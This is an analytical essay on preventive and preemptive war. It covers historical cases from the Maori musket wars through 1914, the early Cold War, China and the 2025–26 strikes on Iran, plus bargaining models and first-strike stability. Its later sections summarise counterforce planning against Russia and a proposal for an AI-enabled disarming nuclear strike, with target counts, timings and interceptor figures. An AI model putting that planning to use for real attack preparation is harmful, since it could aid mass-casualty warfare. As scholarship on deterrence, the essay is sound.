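Before muskets arrived, fighting between Maori tribes was occasional, local and usually limited to short periods in summer. Northern tribes with muskets then began raiding tribes without them, killing or enslaving many people and driving others from their land. The Ngapuhi chief Hongi Hika came home in 1821 with several hundred muskets and led large expeditions south within months. The wars lasted almost 30 years and, by some of the estimates Bas and Coe cite, reduced the Maori population by more than a quarter.

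Bas and Coe describe the wars as preventive. The armed tribes knew that European ships would look for trade elsewhere, so they expected other tribes to have muskets soon. A tribe without muskets could offer land or tribute, but it might take them back once it had guns. Destroying the tribe removed that risk. This explanation is plausible, but Bas and Coe infer it from their model and quote no Maori leader who gave this reason.

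Their account also contains a simpler explanation. Muskets let attackers kill from a distance at little risk to themselves, and potatoes, which also came through European trade, could feed war parties on long journeys. Raiding had become safer and easier, so tribes with grievances might have attacked even if they had expected to keep their monopoly forever. For example, Ngati Whatua had defeated Ngapuhi in about 1807, and Hongi Hika took revenge with muskets in 1825. The historian Angela Ballara has argued that most of the fighting had customary causes like this one, and that muskets made the wars deadlier but did not cause them.

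At first the spread of muskets also spread the fighting, because each newly armed tribe had neighbours that were still unarmed. Different tribes, including Ngati Toa, dominated different regions at different times. Large campaigns became rarer in the 1830s, once most tribes had guns. This decline fits Bas and Coe's model, since no tribe still had a monopoly to protect. But by then many tribes were also exhausted or had moved away, and Christianity was spreading, so it is hard to tell how much of the peace came from the new balance of weapons.

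### Which step happens in practice?

None of these cases contains the whole sequence that Gubrud described. The best-documented step is the last one, attacking before the balance gets worse, because records survive of meetings in which Japan's military leaders argued for it. The Maori evidence for this step is much thinner. Germany is the only one of the three that hid a large part of its buildup, and when its rivals found out, it kept arming but did not attack because it had nothing to attack with.

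A trailing power with ordinary industry would struggle to build a usable lead in secret. After a dozen years of secret work, Germany had ten tanks. A government could hide a design office or a flying school for years, but it could hardly hide the factories and conscripts needed for a major war, so it had to rearm openly long before it was strong enough to strike. Factories that doubled their output in hours or days would remove that obstacle, so the German case is weak evidence about whether a trailing side with such factories could succeed.

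The evidence about motives probably carries over better. Japan's leaders wanted an empire in Asia before they calculated that December 1941 was the best time to fight for one, and Hitler wanted land in the east before he had an army. Both governments already had a reason to fight and used forecasts of the military balance to decide when. Maori tribes with old defeats to avenge may have done something similar. A weaker power that is fairly content with the peace might behave quite differently, but historians have much less evidence about weaker powers that let their best chance to fight pass.

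## How have dominant powers treated fast challengers?

In Gubrud's other unequal case, an old superpower attacks a competitor because the competitor is catching up quickly. The evidence on this case is better, because several governments debated at length whether to attack a challenger, decided against it and left records of the debate.

### Which side starts the war?

In power transition theory, the challenger starts the war. A. F. K. Organski proposed the theory in 1958 and tested it with Jacek Kugler in *The War Ledger* (1980). They argued that the dominant power has little reason to fight because it benefits from the existing international order. In their account, war becomes likely when a dissatisfied challenger becomes roughly as powerful and fights for the status and rewards that the order denies it. Among the strongest powers from 1860 to 1975, they found major wars only where one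 power was overtaking another, and about half of the overtakings led to war.

Dale Copeland, in a volume of *Cornell Studies in Security Affairs*, objected that a state has no reason to attack while it is still rising, since it could win more easily by waiting. The earlier example of Fearon's model set the cost of war at 0.2 a year and patience at d = 0.9. With those values, if a challenger's chance of winning is 0.5 this year and 0.6 next year, fighting now is worth 3 to it and fighting next year is worth 3.6 in today's terms. The challenger also keeps whatever share it already has while it waits.

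Copeland expects the dominant but declining military power to start major wars. Among several great powers, it will do so only if it is clearly stronger than any other. If there are only two, it may attack even when they are about equal. War becomes more likely as the decline looks deeper and harder to avoid. Copeland points out that German leaders did not start either world war until they thought Germany was declining, and that the declining power also brought on seven earlier major wars.

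His objection to power transition theory is strong as long as the challenger can expect to keep rising in peace. In the example, suppose the challenger's present share is 0.4, and its chance of winning would fall to 0.3 if its rival struck first. The challenger then does better to attack now if it thinks the chance of such a strike during the year is more than one in three. Gubrud's secret builder also fits poorly with both theories, since it rises quickly and then expects to decline.

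The two theories can describe the same war differently. Germany in 1914 was both a challenger to Britain, the long-dominant power, and a strong state that feared being overtaken by Russia. Organski and Kugler's own figures show that Germany had already passed Britain by then. They concluded that the world wars came after the challenger had overtaken the dominant country but before the challenger's coalition had overtaken the opposing one, which is a looser claim than the original.

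Jack Levy, in *Preventive War*, expects the motive for a preventive attack to grow with the size of the coming power shift, and to be stronger if the shift looks permanent and the rival looks likely to exploit it. A fast rise can add to the motive because it leaves leaders less time to find allies, arm or negotiate, and because leaders who can't tell how far the rival will rise may judge by its speed. Even a small shift can provoke an attack if it takes the rival past a threshold, such as acquiring its first nuclear weapon.

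A state considering a limited strike must weigh whether the strike will work, whether the target will retaliate, and how soon it could rebuild. Levy could not think of any war that the preventive motive would have been enough to cause by itself. Cases where the motive was present but no war followed are therefore especially useful.

### Britain and the German fleet

Germany began building a battle fleet against Britain in 1898. A draft memo from its naval office, published as *The “Risk Fleet”* by German History in Documents and Images, explained the reasoning in February 1900. The office believed Britain would hesitate to risk its home fleet against a German one two-thirds as strong, because Britain had no army that could protect the country if that fleet lost. It also thought Britain could not simply build faster, because the British had so many old ships to replace and struggled to recruit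 sailors.

A fleet with two-thirds as many ships as its rival has only four-ninths of its rival's fighting strength under Lanchester's square law. German planners hoped to make up the difference with better training and more of their ships in service.

The plan's weakness was that an unfinished fleet would be large enough to alarm Britain but too small to deter it. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the programme, noted on 22 February 1905 that the next five years would be the greatest "danger zone" for Germany, according to the historian Ivo Nikolai Lambi. Roads to the Great War's *The Tirpitz Danger Zone* (2021) says that before any war Tirpitz wanted to finish the battleships, submarines, bigger harbours, forts on the island of Heligoland and a wider Kiel Canal that would let large warships move quickly between the North Sea and the Baltic.

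German leaders had in mind Britain's 1807 attack on Copenhagen, the capital of neutral Denmark, which was meant to keep the Danish fleet out of French hands. In late 1904 Sir John Fisher, the new professional head of the Royal Navy, apparently suggested to King Edward VII that Britain make a similar attack on the German fleet at Kiel. British newspapers with links to Fisher were discussing the same idea.

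Dunley (2015), in *Sir John Fisher and the policy of strategic deterrence, 1904-1908*, argues that Fisher was trying to frighten Germany rather than planning an attack. The Admiralty's records contain no study of such an attack, and Fisher told the story to a journalist he had only just met. But the minister in charge of the navy thought Fisher was serious.

German leaders took the threat of a British attack seriously. The kaiser wanted to prepare quietly for one in the spring of 1905, and his army and navy staffs planned to seize Danish territory to keep British ships out of the Baltic. British officials found these fears hard to believe. In January 1905 the German ambassador in London wrote that the British "do not realise that we fear them". On 3 February a junior British navy minister said in a speech that the navy would get its blow in before the other side had time to read about the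 declaration of war. Tirpitz wrote his note on the danger zone 19 days later.

Dunley credits Fisher's threats with some success. In 1906 the kaiser gave way to France in a dispute over Morocco, partly because he thought the German navy was not ready for war. But the threats also gave Germany a reason to plan its own early move against Denmark, which could make a crisis less stable.

Britain never launched a first strike against Germany's growing fleet. 1914-1918-online's *The Making of a Naval Race* describes how France and Russia dominated British naval planning until after 1906. By the time Germany became its main naval concern, Britain had found that it could outbuild its challenger. It raised taxes in the People's Budget of 1909, which caused a constitutional crisis, and kept ordering ships. Germany's government had much more trouble raising money, and many of its officials wanted to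 spend what it had on the army.

When war began in 1914, Britain had 45 modern battleships and battlecruisers in service or under construction, and Germany had 26. Roads to the Great War counts 29 British and 22 German ships already in commission, which leaves 16 British and four German ships under construction. Counting both groups, Germany had 58 per cent as many ships as Britain, which under the square law gave it a third of Britain's strength.

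A dominant power can avoid the pressure to attack a challenger preventively if it has more money and the competition is slow, as Britain did in its naval race with Germany. Battleships took years to build and were hard to hide. Even so, in 1909 the British suspected that Germany was secretly speeding up its programme, while Germans feared that a British strike was imminent. Attempts to agree on limits failed because neither government would accept an arrangement that left it worse off, and the danger passed mainly because Britain outbuilt Germany.

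### Germany and Russia in 1914

On land, Germany expected to be overtaken. Russia planned to complete its army reforms and railway improvements by 1917. Levy writes that German commanders were confident they could beat Russia alone for years to come, but feared that after 1917 they might lose a war against Russia and France together.

On 8 December 1912 the kaiser met his military chiefs. According to *The War Council*, a record published by German History in Documents and Images, the army's chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, considered war inevitable and wanted it "the sooner, the better". Tirpitz asked for a delay of a year and a half, enough time to finish widening the Kiel Canal. Moltke replied that the navy would still not be ready by then and that the army's position would get worse, because Germany's limited finances let its opponents arm faster.

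No war followed that meeting. *The First World War* recounts that Moltke later urged the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, to seize any opportunity for a pre-emptive war. That is the book's term; in the terms used here, the war would have been preventive. The political leaders did not yet share Moltke's view. On 28 June 1914, a Bosnian Serb assassin killed the heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary, Germany's main ally. Lambi writes that the German army saw the crisis as the chance for the preventive war it had advocated since 1912. The army thought its artillery and rifles were better than those of Russia and France, and that changes to French military service had temporarily weakened the French army.

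Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor in 1914, admitted in 1918 that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war". *The Illusion of Limited War* (Jarausch, 2012) reports that he recalled the generals saying Germany could still go to war without being defeated, but would not be able to in two years. He also said that Germany could not abandon Austria, and that only better relations with Britain could have prevented the war. By the time he said this, he had good reason to spread the blame.

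Jarausch argues that Bethmann took a calculated risk. The chancellor backed an Austrian war against Serbia, hoped it would stay in the Balkans, and accepted that it might bring in Russia and France. If they backed down, the coalition against Germany might split. The gamble failed when Russia mobilised and Germany's war plan took its army through Belgium, which brought in Britain.

Historians have disagreed for a century about Germany's motives in the First World War. Fritz Fischer and others argued that Germany provoked the war deliberately, while Gerhard Ritter and his allies called it defensive. Marc Trachtenberg accepts that Germany's war was preventive but finds similar thinking among Russian and French leaders, according to a review on H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for international history. If he is right, the declining power was not the only one that feared a worsening balance.

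The outbreak of war in 1914 is still the best case for Copeland's theory and the closest match to Gubrud's worried superpower. Britain could hope to outspend Germany, but Moltke did not think Germany could outspend Russia and France. Germany had had a motive for preventive war since at least 1912, but it took an assassination and a frightened ally, Austria-Hungary, to turn that motive into a war.

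### The United States and the Soviet Union, 1945–1954

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, an unusually clear advantage that few expected to last. Some American officers, senators and scientists wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it built a bomb, or at least to fight before it had many. The mathematician John von Neumann, a government adviser, was among the most emphatic. He reportedly said that if others proposed bombing the Russians tomorrow, he would ask why not do it today.

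Calls for preventive war grew louder after the first Soviet nuclear test in August 1949 and the outbreak of the Korean War in June 1950. In a Gallup poll that July, 14 per cent of Americans favoured declaring war on the Soviet Union at once. In a public speech in August, the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, suggested starting a war to compel cooperation for peace. President Truman's administration disowned the speech. The air force then suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its Air War College, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites within a week if ordered to.

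Truman rejected preventive war as policy, but the idea tempted him too. In his private journal in January 1952, frustrated by the war in Korea, he sketched a ten-day ultimatum to Moscow that would have ended in the destruction of Soviet and Chinese cities, but he never sent it.

Such a war would also have been very hard for the United States to win. It had only about nine atomic bombs in 1946. In May 1949 a panel of officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would not by itself force a Soviet surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe. NSC-68, the US government's main strategy paper of 1950, reached a similar conclusion and added that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

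The paper recommended a huge military buildup instead. American defence spending more than tripled by 1953, and the United States developed the hydrogen bomb. Like Britain before 1914, the United States had a richer economy than its challenger and chose to use that wealth to strengthen its military.

The question of preventive war came up again under President Eisenhower, when American forces were far stronger. In his 1953 letter about the cost of endless deterrence, he wrote that the government might have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best moment. In May 1954, a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed considering "deliberately precipitating war" with the Soviet Union before its hydrogen bombs became a serious threat. Eisenhower raised the question more than once in the National Security Council and said he was not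 being facetious.

In autumn 1954 Eisenhower approved a policy paper that rejected preventive war outright. That June he had asked senior officers what they would do, after a victory, with a shattered territory from the Elbe to Vladivostok that had no government and a starving population. Fearon's and Powell's simple models leave out this problem, because the winner in them receives a prize worth having.

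Bas and Coe argue that the United States misjudged how soon the Soviet Union would get the bomb. This can explain some of the restraint before 1949, but not why the United States still did not attack in 1954, when it had well over a thousand nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had perhaps 150. By then American leaders knew that the gap would close. They feared that an attack would leave Europe devastated and bring some Soviet retaliation, but they also did not see war as inevitable and thought they could live with a stronger Soviet Union.

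### China's bomb in 1963 and 1964

China was a more tempting target for a limited strike than the Soviet Union because it was much weaker and had only a small set of nuclear facilities. The prospect of a Chinese bomb alarmed President Kennedy, and in 1963 his advisers studied ways to stop it, including air strikes and sabotage by agents from Taiwan.

Kennedy hoped the Soviet Union would act against the Chinese nuclear programme, or at least accept American action. In July 1963 he told Averell Harriman, who was going to Moscow to negotiate a nuclear test ban, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would do either. Khrushchev played down the danger and showed no interest.

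In April 1964 Robert Johnson of the State Department argued against attacking China's nuclear facilities. He thought a few Chinese weapons would not change the balance of power much, and that China would be unlikely to use them unless someone attacked its territory. American intelligence might not have found all the important sites. Even a successful strike would only delay China's program, and it would do the United States serious political harm. Some officials disagreed, particularly about how valuable the delay would be.

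On 15 September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers recommended against an unprovoked attack on China's nuclear facilities, and he agreed. They preferred to let China test a bomb, but would reconsider if war with China broke out for another reason. Ten days later the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, sounded out the Soviet ambassador about the Chinese program, and the ambassador treated a Chinese bomb as inevitable. China exploded its first device on 16 October.

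China's test showed that the doubts about the target list were justified. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb and concentrated on a suspected reactor, but the Chinese had used enriched uranium from a plant whose progress the analysts had underestimated. A strike that summer could have hit the wrong place and left the programme's most important material intact.

### The Soviet Union and China in 1969

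By 1969 China had a small nuclear arsenal and was openly hostile to the Soviet Union. On 2 March Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on a disputed island in the Ussuri River. More fighting followed there, and in August Soviet troops destroyed a Chinese unit on the border of Xinjiang.

On 18 August a Soviet embassy official in Washington, Boris Davydov, asked an American diplomat how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear facilities. Soviet diplomats and newspapers dropped similar hints elsewhere. President Nixon had already told his advisers that letting the Soviet Union crush China would be against American interests.

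Scholars disagree about whether Moscow seriously considered an attack. In a secondhand account published years later, Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected, wrote that the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, wanted to use huge nuclear weapons against China. According to Shevchenko, General Nikolai Ogarkov warned that a few bombs would not destroy a country that size and that a larger attack risked world war. The hints could also have been meant to force China into talks. If so, they worked, since the two prime ministers met at Beijing airport on 11 September and border negotiations began in October.

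Moscow had several reasons to hold back. China might have had a few weapons left to fire, and could have fought a long ground war along a very long border. The United States had made its displeasure clear. The Soviet Union was also in no danger of falling behind China soon, whatever its longer-term fears.

China's leaders took the threat seriously enough to leave Beijing in October and put their forces on alert. Soviet observers could have mistaken the alert for preparations to attack. In this way, a threat of preventive attack can create the conditions for a preemptive war, as Fisher's talk about Kiel might have done in 1905.

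### How common are these attacks?

A few famous crises can't show how often the motive leads to war, so some scholars have studied larger samples. Dan Reiter, in *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), examined wars between states since 1816 and found only three that were preemptive: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and Israel's attack in 1967. He thought one reason was that attacking first is politically damaging. Governments that feared an attack also usually had time to communicate with each other.

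His finding supports Fearon's doubt that first-strike advantages often cause war by themselves, but it is less informative about preventive war. His three cases are also hard to classify, since Germany's leaders in 1914 feared both Russia's mobilisation that July and the strength Russia would have by 1917.

Douglas Lemke, in *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War* (2003), tested the preventive motive statistically and found little support for it. Levy objects that such studies usually rely on a single index of national power, built from measures such as population, steel production and army size. Such an index would not capture well Germany's worry about Russian railways in 1914 or Israel's worry about a Czech arms sale to Egypt in 1956. The objection is a good one, although it explains why the evidence is weak without supplying better evidence. It applies even more strongly to a breakthrough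 in computing or manufacturing, which might change the military balance before it changed any national total.

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. Attacks or plans were more likely if the two countries had fought violently before, if the country seeking the bomb was highly autocratic, and if their foreign policies differed widely. Whether states attacked or considered attacking therefore depended heavily on who was building the bomb, as well as on how much power it would bring.

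Many attacks on nuclear programmes took place during existing wars. Allied forces hit a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway during the Second World War, Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished reactor at Bushehr in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi sites in 1991. Israel's destruction of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 was a rare attack outside active fighting, although the two countries were formally still at war. Iraq responded by putting more effort into a secret enrichment programme, and the raid may have made its government more determined to build nuclear weapons.

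### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. Israeli officials called the attack preemptive, but it was mainly preventive. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran could produce a nuclear weapon within a year, or even within a few months. Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten weapons if enriched further. But the American director of national intelligence had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a weapon.

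The moment was also unusually favourable for Israel. It had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, in 2024, and had damaged Iran's air defences that October. Iran was therefore less able to resist or retaliate than two years earlier, and Israel could not expect this weakness to last.

Israeli forces killed senior commanders and nuclear scientists and bombed enrichment facilities at Natanz and other sites. On 22 June American bombers dropped 14 very large bombs on Natanz and on Fordow, an enrichment plant under a mountain, while a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. Iran fired hundreds of ballistic missiles at Israel, killing about 30 people, and attacked an American base in Qatar after giving warning. A ceasefire began on 24 June.

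President Trump said the strikes had obliterated the sites. An early American military intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear program at a few months, and the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months. Everyone agreed that the known plants were severely damaged, but they disagreed about how much equipment Iran had elsewhere and how quickly it could use it.

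The strikes destroyed much of Iran's machinery for enriching uranium, but they also made its existing stock of enriched uranium harder to track. The material fits into containers that a truck can carry, and Iran stopped cooperating with inspectors after the attack, so they could no longer verify where it was.

On 28 February 2026, eight months after the ceasefire, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. This time they hit military and government sites and killed several senior officials, including the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The Trump administration cited an imminent Iranian threat and the need to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. It also said that Iran would have retaliated against American bases once Israel attacked, so the United States had to act first. Another aim was to bring the Iranian opposition to power.

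These reasons are of different kinds. The nuclear argument is preventive. The argument about American bases is preemptive, but the expected Iranian attack would have been a response to an ally's first strike. Regime change is a separate aim, although it could solve the commitment problem if the new government didn't want the bomb. With so many reasons, it is hard to say how much the nuclear programme influenced the decision.

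The second attack fits Bas and Coe's expectation that a state using limited strikes to delay a rival may have to repeat them. It was also much wider than the first, which would make sense if the attackers thought that bombing facilities had not delayed Iran long enough. But killing a country's leaders does not account for its uranium or remove what its engineers know. Any future Iranian government could also conclude, from having been attacked twice without a bomb, that it needs one.

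Iran was never about to overtake Israel or the United States, so its case is weak evidence of how a dominant power treats an equal. It is closer to the threshold Levy describes, where a much weaker state is about to gain one weapon that would change what others can safely do to it.

### Why some challengers escaped attack

Fear of retaliation helps explain why Iran was attacked and the Soviet Union in 1950 was not. Iran's missiles could hurt Israel, but the Soviet army could have overrun western Europe. Yet Germany went to war in 1914 against Russia and France, two great powers that could retaliate on an enormous scale. Its leaders feared a later war more, and Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg hoped that the other side would back down. The threat of retaliation may therefore not protect a challenger whose rival expects a later war to be worse.

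An attacker's confidence in its target list mattered most for limited strikes. American officials in 1964 were not sure that they had found China's key plants. Israel and the United States knew much more about Iran's plants, partly because international inspectors had been visiting them for years. Inspections that reassure a rival can also help it plan an attack, as in Iraq. But even a good list goes out of date once the targeted country starts to move what is on it.

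Domestic politics restrained some governments more than others. Silverstone describes a long-standing claim that democracies cannot start preventive wars. Truman's and Eisenhower's decisions seem to support it, and Silverstone has argued that British leaders in 1936 also feared that a preventive war against Germany would leave an unstable and illegitimate peace. The invasion of Iraq and the attacks on Iran are strong evidence against the strict form of the claim. A weaker version is more plausible, in which voters and officials oppose a huge unprovoked war but will tolerate an attack if they expect few losses. Levy adds that elected leaders may prefer to delay because their successors will face the consequences.

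Whether a great power hoped to outcompete its challenger best distinguishes the cases that led to war from those that did not. Britain in 1909 and the United States in 1950 could raise more money than their rivals, and did, whereas Moltke thought Germany could not. With so few cases, this is only suggestive, and governments that have decided against war for other reasons may convince themselves that they can win the arms race.

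This restraint also depends the most on time. Britain needed several years to order, pay for and launch the ships that settled its race with Germany, and the American buildup after 1950 took about three years. The superpower in the worked example of self-copying factories has only 80 minutes. It could still win the race if its own factories doubled faster, but it would have to trust its estimate of the doubling rates without the years of evidence that reassured Britain.

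## Do nuclear weapons remove the incentive?

A dominant power that expects to lose an arms race may still hold back from striking first if its challenger has nuclear weapons. The challenger needs a *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike, but it doesn't have to match the dominant power's forces. States get this capability mainly by hiding some of their weapons or keeping them moving, in submarines or on road-mobile launchers.

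Suppose a state has 100 nuclear weapons and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If those chances are independent, the attacker has only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all. An army that lost 99 per cent of its tanks would be defeated, but a single surviving warhead can destroy one of the attacker's cities, and few gains would justify that loss.

In *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his chapter in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon compares earlier wars between great powers to wrestling matches, which depend on size, strength and skill. Nuclear weapons can reach an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so a conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, and the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. North Korea has 7 per cent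 of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it fairly safe from invasion. A state with a lead in other arms might still be able, for example, to take a piece of territory that a nuclear power would not risk its own cities to keep.

In the bargaining models, the damage from nuclear retaliation gives both sides a wide range of settlements that they prefer to war. But if a first strike would destroy most of the other side's retaliatory weapons, the attacker would suffer less damage, and the first-strike incentive can return.

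### Gubrud on nuclear arsenals

In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud expected nuclear weapons to remain a powerful deterrent until self-replicating production had become very refined. He then described how such production could undo that deterrent. Machines built by assemblers could dig deep, scattered shelters for a whole population, perhaps within days. Sabotage devices as small as insects could enter a rival's territory in peacetime and disable its weapons at a set time. Swarms of tiny sensors would make it impossible to hide a missile submarine.

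Missile defence has traditionally had to be almost perfect, because a single warhead that gets through does unacceptable damage. An attacker can also set warheads to explode when an interceptor reaches them, which opens a gap in the defence. A defender with self-copying factories could respond by making small, capable interceptors in almost any number. Gubrud thought an advanced power with all these tools could probably disarm even the United States of 1997 without suffering retaliation.

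He added that this assumes the rival does not respond. A trailing nuclear power could enlarge its arsenal, hide it better and develop missiles that get past the new defences. He estimated that, using only conventional technology, China or India could build tens of thousands of warheads in about a decade, and the United States could build hundreds of thousands. Assemblers could raise those numbers into the millions. Radiation also damages very small machines, so a desperate state might build weapons designed to make whole regions too radioactive for both the machines and people.

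The trailing power needs a decade to build a larger arsenal by ordinary means, while its rival might need only days to build shelters and interceptors. If the trailing power waits until its rival has working assemblers, it will probably be too late, so it has to act on a forecast. If it sees the rival digging shelters in a crisis, its existing weapons will remain a threat for only a few days.

### The cost of going first and the cost of waiting

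During the Cold War, RAND analysts tried to measure how strongly a crisis would push each side to attack. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) said that first-strike stability exists if neither superpower thinks the other has a motive to strike first in a crisis. They compared the cost of striking first with the cost of waiting and risking an enemy strike. In *Analysis of Decisions in Multilateral Engagements*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper, Canavan (2001) divides the cost of striking first by the cost of striking second. A ratio close to 1 means that striking first gains little.

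Suppose a weaker state has 200 warheads, all at known bases, and a stronger state has 100 cities. A surprise attack on the bases destroys 180 of the warheads, and each warhead the weaker state launches destroys one city. The stronger state loses 20 cities if it strikes first and all 100 if the weaker state does, so the ratio of these losses is 0.2. If the stronger state loses nothing when peace holds, this ratio is also the threshold for attacking, because it loses less on average by striking first if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 20 per cent.

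| Weaker state's forces | Warheads left after a first strike | Cities the stronger state loses if it strikes first | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 at known bases | 20 | 20 | 0.2 |
| 100 at known bases | 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 400 at known bases | 40 | 40 | 0.4 |
| 150 at known bases, 50 hidden | 65 | 65 | 0.65 |
| 200 at known bases, and the stronger state can shoot down 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Hiding a quarter of the warheads does more for stability than doubling their number. Kent and colleagues likewise concluded that weapon types and basing matter more than totals, and that cutting arsenals without improving basing could make a first strike more tempting.

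A defence that can stop 20 warheads would do little against an attack with all 200, but it would stop the entire retaliation if a first strike had already destroyed the other 180. This helps explain why Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, found that nationwide missile defences would generally erode first-strike stability between the superpowers. They thought a thinner defence, meant for accidental launches or other countries' missiles, might be harmless. According to both RAND studies, the American and Soviet forces of the time were fairly stable.

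Uncertainty about who will manage to strike first can also restrain both sides. In one of Canavan's examples, two equally armed states each face a loss of 0.33 for striking first, 0.74 for striking second and 0.38 for doing nothing. Doing nothing counts as a loss because these states are moderately aggressive and want to damage each other. A state that was certain of going first would attack. But if each has an even chance of going first, the expected loss from a confrontation is about 0.54, and both prefer to do nothing. A state would have to be about 88 per cent sure of going first before it wanted to fight. Better sensors and faster computers could give a government that confidence, whether or not it was justified.

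### Why the weaker side may launch early

The stronger state in the table has an obvious reason to strike first, because doing so can save up to 80 cities. The weaker state can't save itself this way. If its rival has plenty of well-protected warheads, the weaker state will lose its cities whoever starts the war.

A weaker nuclear power that can threaten its rival with 200 warheads before an attack but only 20 afterwards has a reason to *launch on warning*, which means firing as soon as its radars or satellites report incoming missiles. In Canavan's analysis of strong and weak nuclear powers, the weak side even has a reason to preempt. The strong side can mount a large first strike with a small fraction of its forces, after which the weak side can manage only a small second strike with everything it has left. The strong side's incentive to attack increases when the weak side's arsenal is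 very small.

These motives can reinforce each other in a crisis. The weaker state knows how much its rival would gain by going first, so it prepares to fire quickly. The stronger state sees those preparations and raises its estimate of the chance of an attack. In the example, it strikes once that estimate passes one in five. Leaders may not make such a calculation at all. In *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, Davis (1989) argued that they might strike first out of desperation, having convinced themselves that the enemy was about to do so.

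### American plans for disarming Russia

*Counterforce* is an attack on the enemy's weapons, especially nuclear weapons, to prevent retaliation. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (2026), the Substack writer pimpale describes a secret American 1983 study that found that, under generous assumptions, the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos.

The same essay summarises *The End of MAD?* (2006), in which the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press worked out how the United States might disarm Russia. ("MAD" stands for mutual assured destruction.) They counted 799 targets, including silos, airfields and the garrisons of mobile launchers, and calculated that the attack would take 2,890 warheads. Submarine missiles would destroy the garrisons and airfields. More submarine missiles, together with bombers and cruise missiles, would hit the silos, and land-based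 missiles would follow a few minutes later. To get enough submarines into position, the navy would keep those already at sea past their scheduled return while sending out their replacements on time.

Lieber and Press expected Russia's leaders to need at least 15 minutes to understand the attack and order a response. According to pimpale, a submarine-launched missile on a low trajectory can hit a target 3,000 kilometres inland in about 10 minutes.

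Lieber and Press's plan depends on catching Russia at a low level of alert, and Russia's forces were in much worse condition in 2006 than they are now. The attack also has to work almost perfectly the first time. If it missed one target in a hundred, eight would survive, and some of those could hold several warheads. A government also needs a motive for such a war. Even if Lieber and Press were right that the United States could have disarmed Russia, it had little reason to, and it didn't try.

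### Could AI make a disarming strike work?

In pimpale's view, the main obstacle to a disarming strike is cost. The satellites, interceptors and guidance systems it would require use known technologies, but no country can yet build enough of them. Even AI that was not superintelligent could make them far cheaper by doing most of the engineering. The essay sets its scenario in the 2030s and considers only the United States and China as possible attackers.

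The most feasible attack in the scenario comes without warning in peacetime, when most of the victim's weapons are in silos, ports, airfields and garrisons, and the attacker has to find only a few submarines at sea. Cyberattacks and strikes on the leadership could delay the order to retaliate. If the victim is on alert, its mobile launchers will be on the roads or in shelters. Radar satellites and automated image analysis might still find most of them, but the victim could build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly.

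The attacker also needs defences against whatever survives. The United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, each with about a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. Firing four at every warhead would give a 96 per cent chance of stopping each one, but 11 warheads would use up all 44 interceptors. The essay proposes thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit. It estimates that a country with a large enough lead in AI would need two to five years to prepare the whole attack.

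These plans conflict. A surprise attack works best if the victim is off guard, but nobody could put 100,000 interceptors into orbit unnoticed, and a rival that watched this happen for years could keep more submarines at sea and more launchers on the move. The essay acknowledges that keeping a deterrent tends to be easier than breaking one, but predicts that the attacker's better AI will overcome new countermeasures faster than the victim can devise them. That is plausible for software but less convincing for tunnels and decoys, which are much simpler to build than a system that can reliably see through them.

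### Fearon's case for the deterrent

Fearon doubts that even superintelligent AI could make a disarming strike reliable. The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, launchers, bombers and buried weapons at about the same time. This would take thousands of uncertain steps, and the attacker could never test the whole plan. AI could run better simulations, but without data from real attempts, the attacker would have no good way to tell whether the predicted chance of success was right. Fearon cites Edward Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which makes the stronger claim that combining the data from enough sensors to find every weapon may be computationally intractable.

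A state without advanced AI would also have many ways to protect its deterrent. It could use decoys, move its launchers at random and cut its command systems off from outside networks. It could put missile submarines in a large lake, such as Baikal in Russia or Qinghai in China, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow. If missile defences became nearly perfect, it could send warheads by undersea drone or smuggle them into the enemy's cities in advance. Hackers might disable its command system for a while, but the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the system recovered.

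Some of these measures are dangerous in themselves. A missile that needs no contact after launch is hard to hack, but nobody can call it off. Fearon also accepts that AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed in the short run, and that politics and organisation would determine how fast the other side responded.

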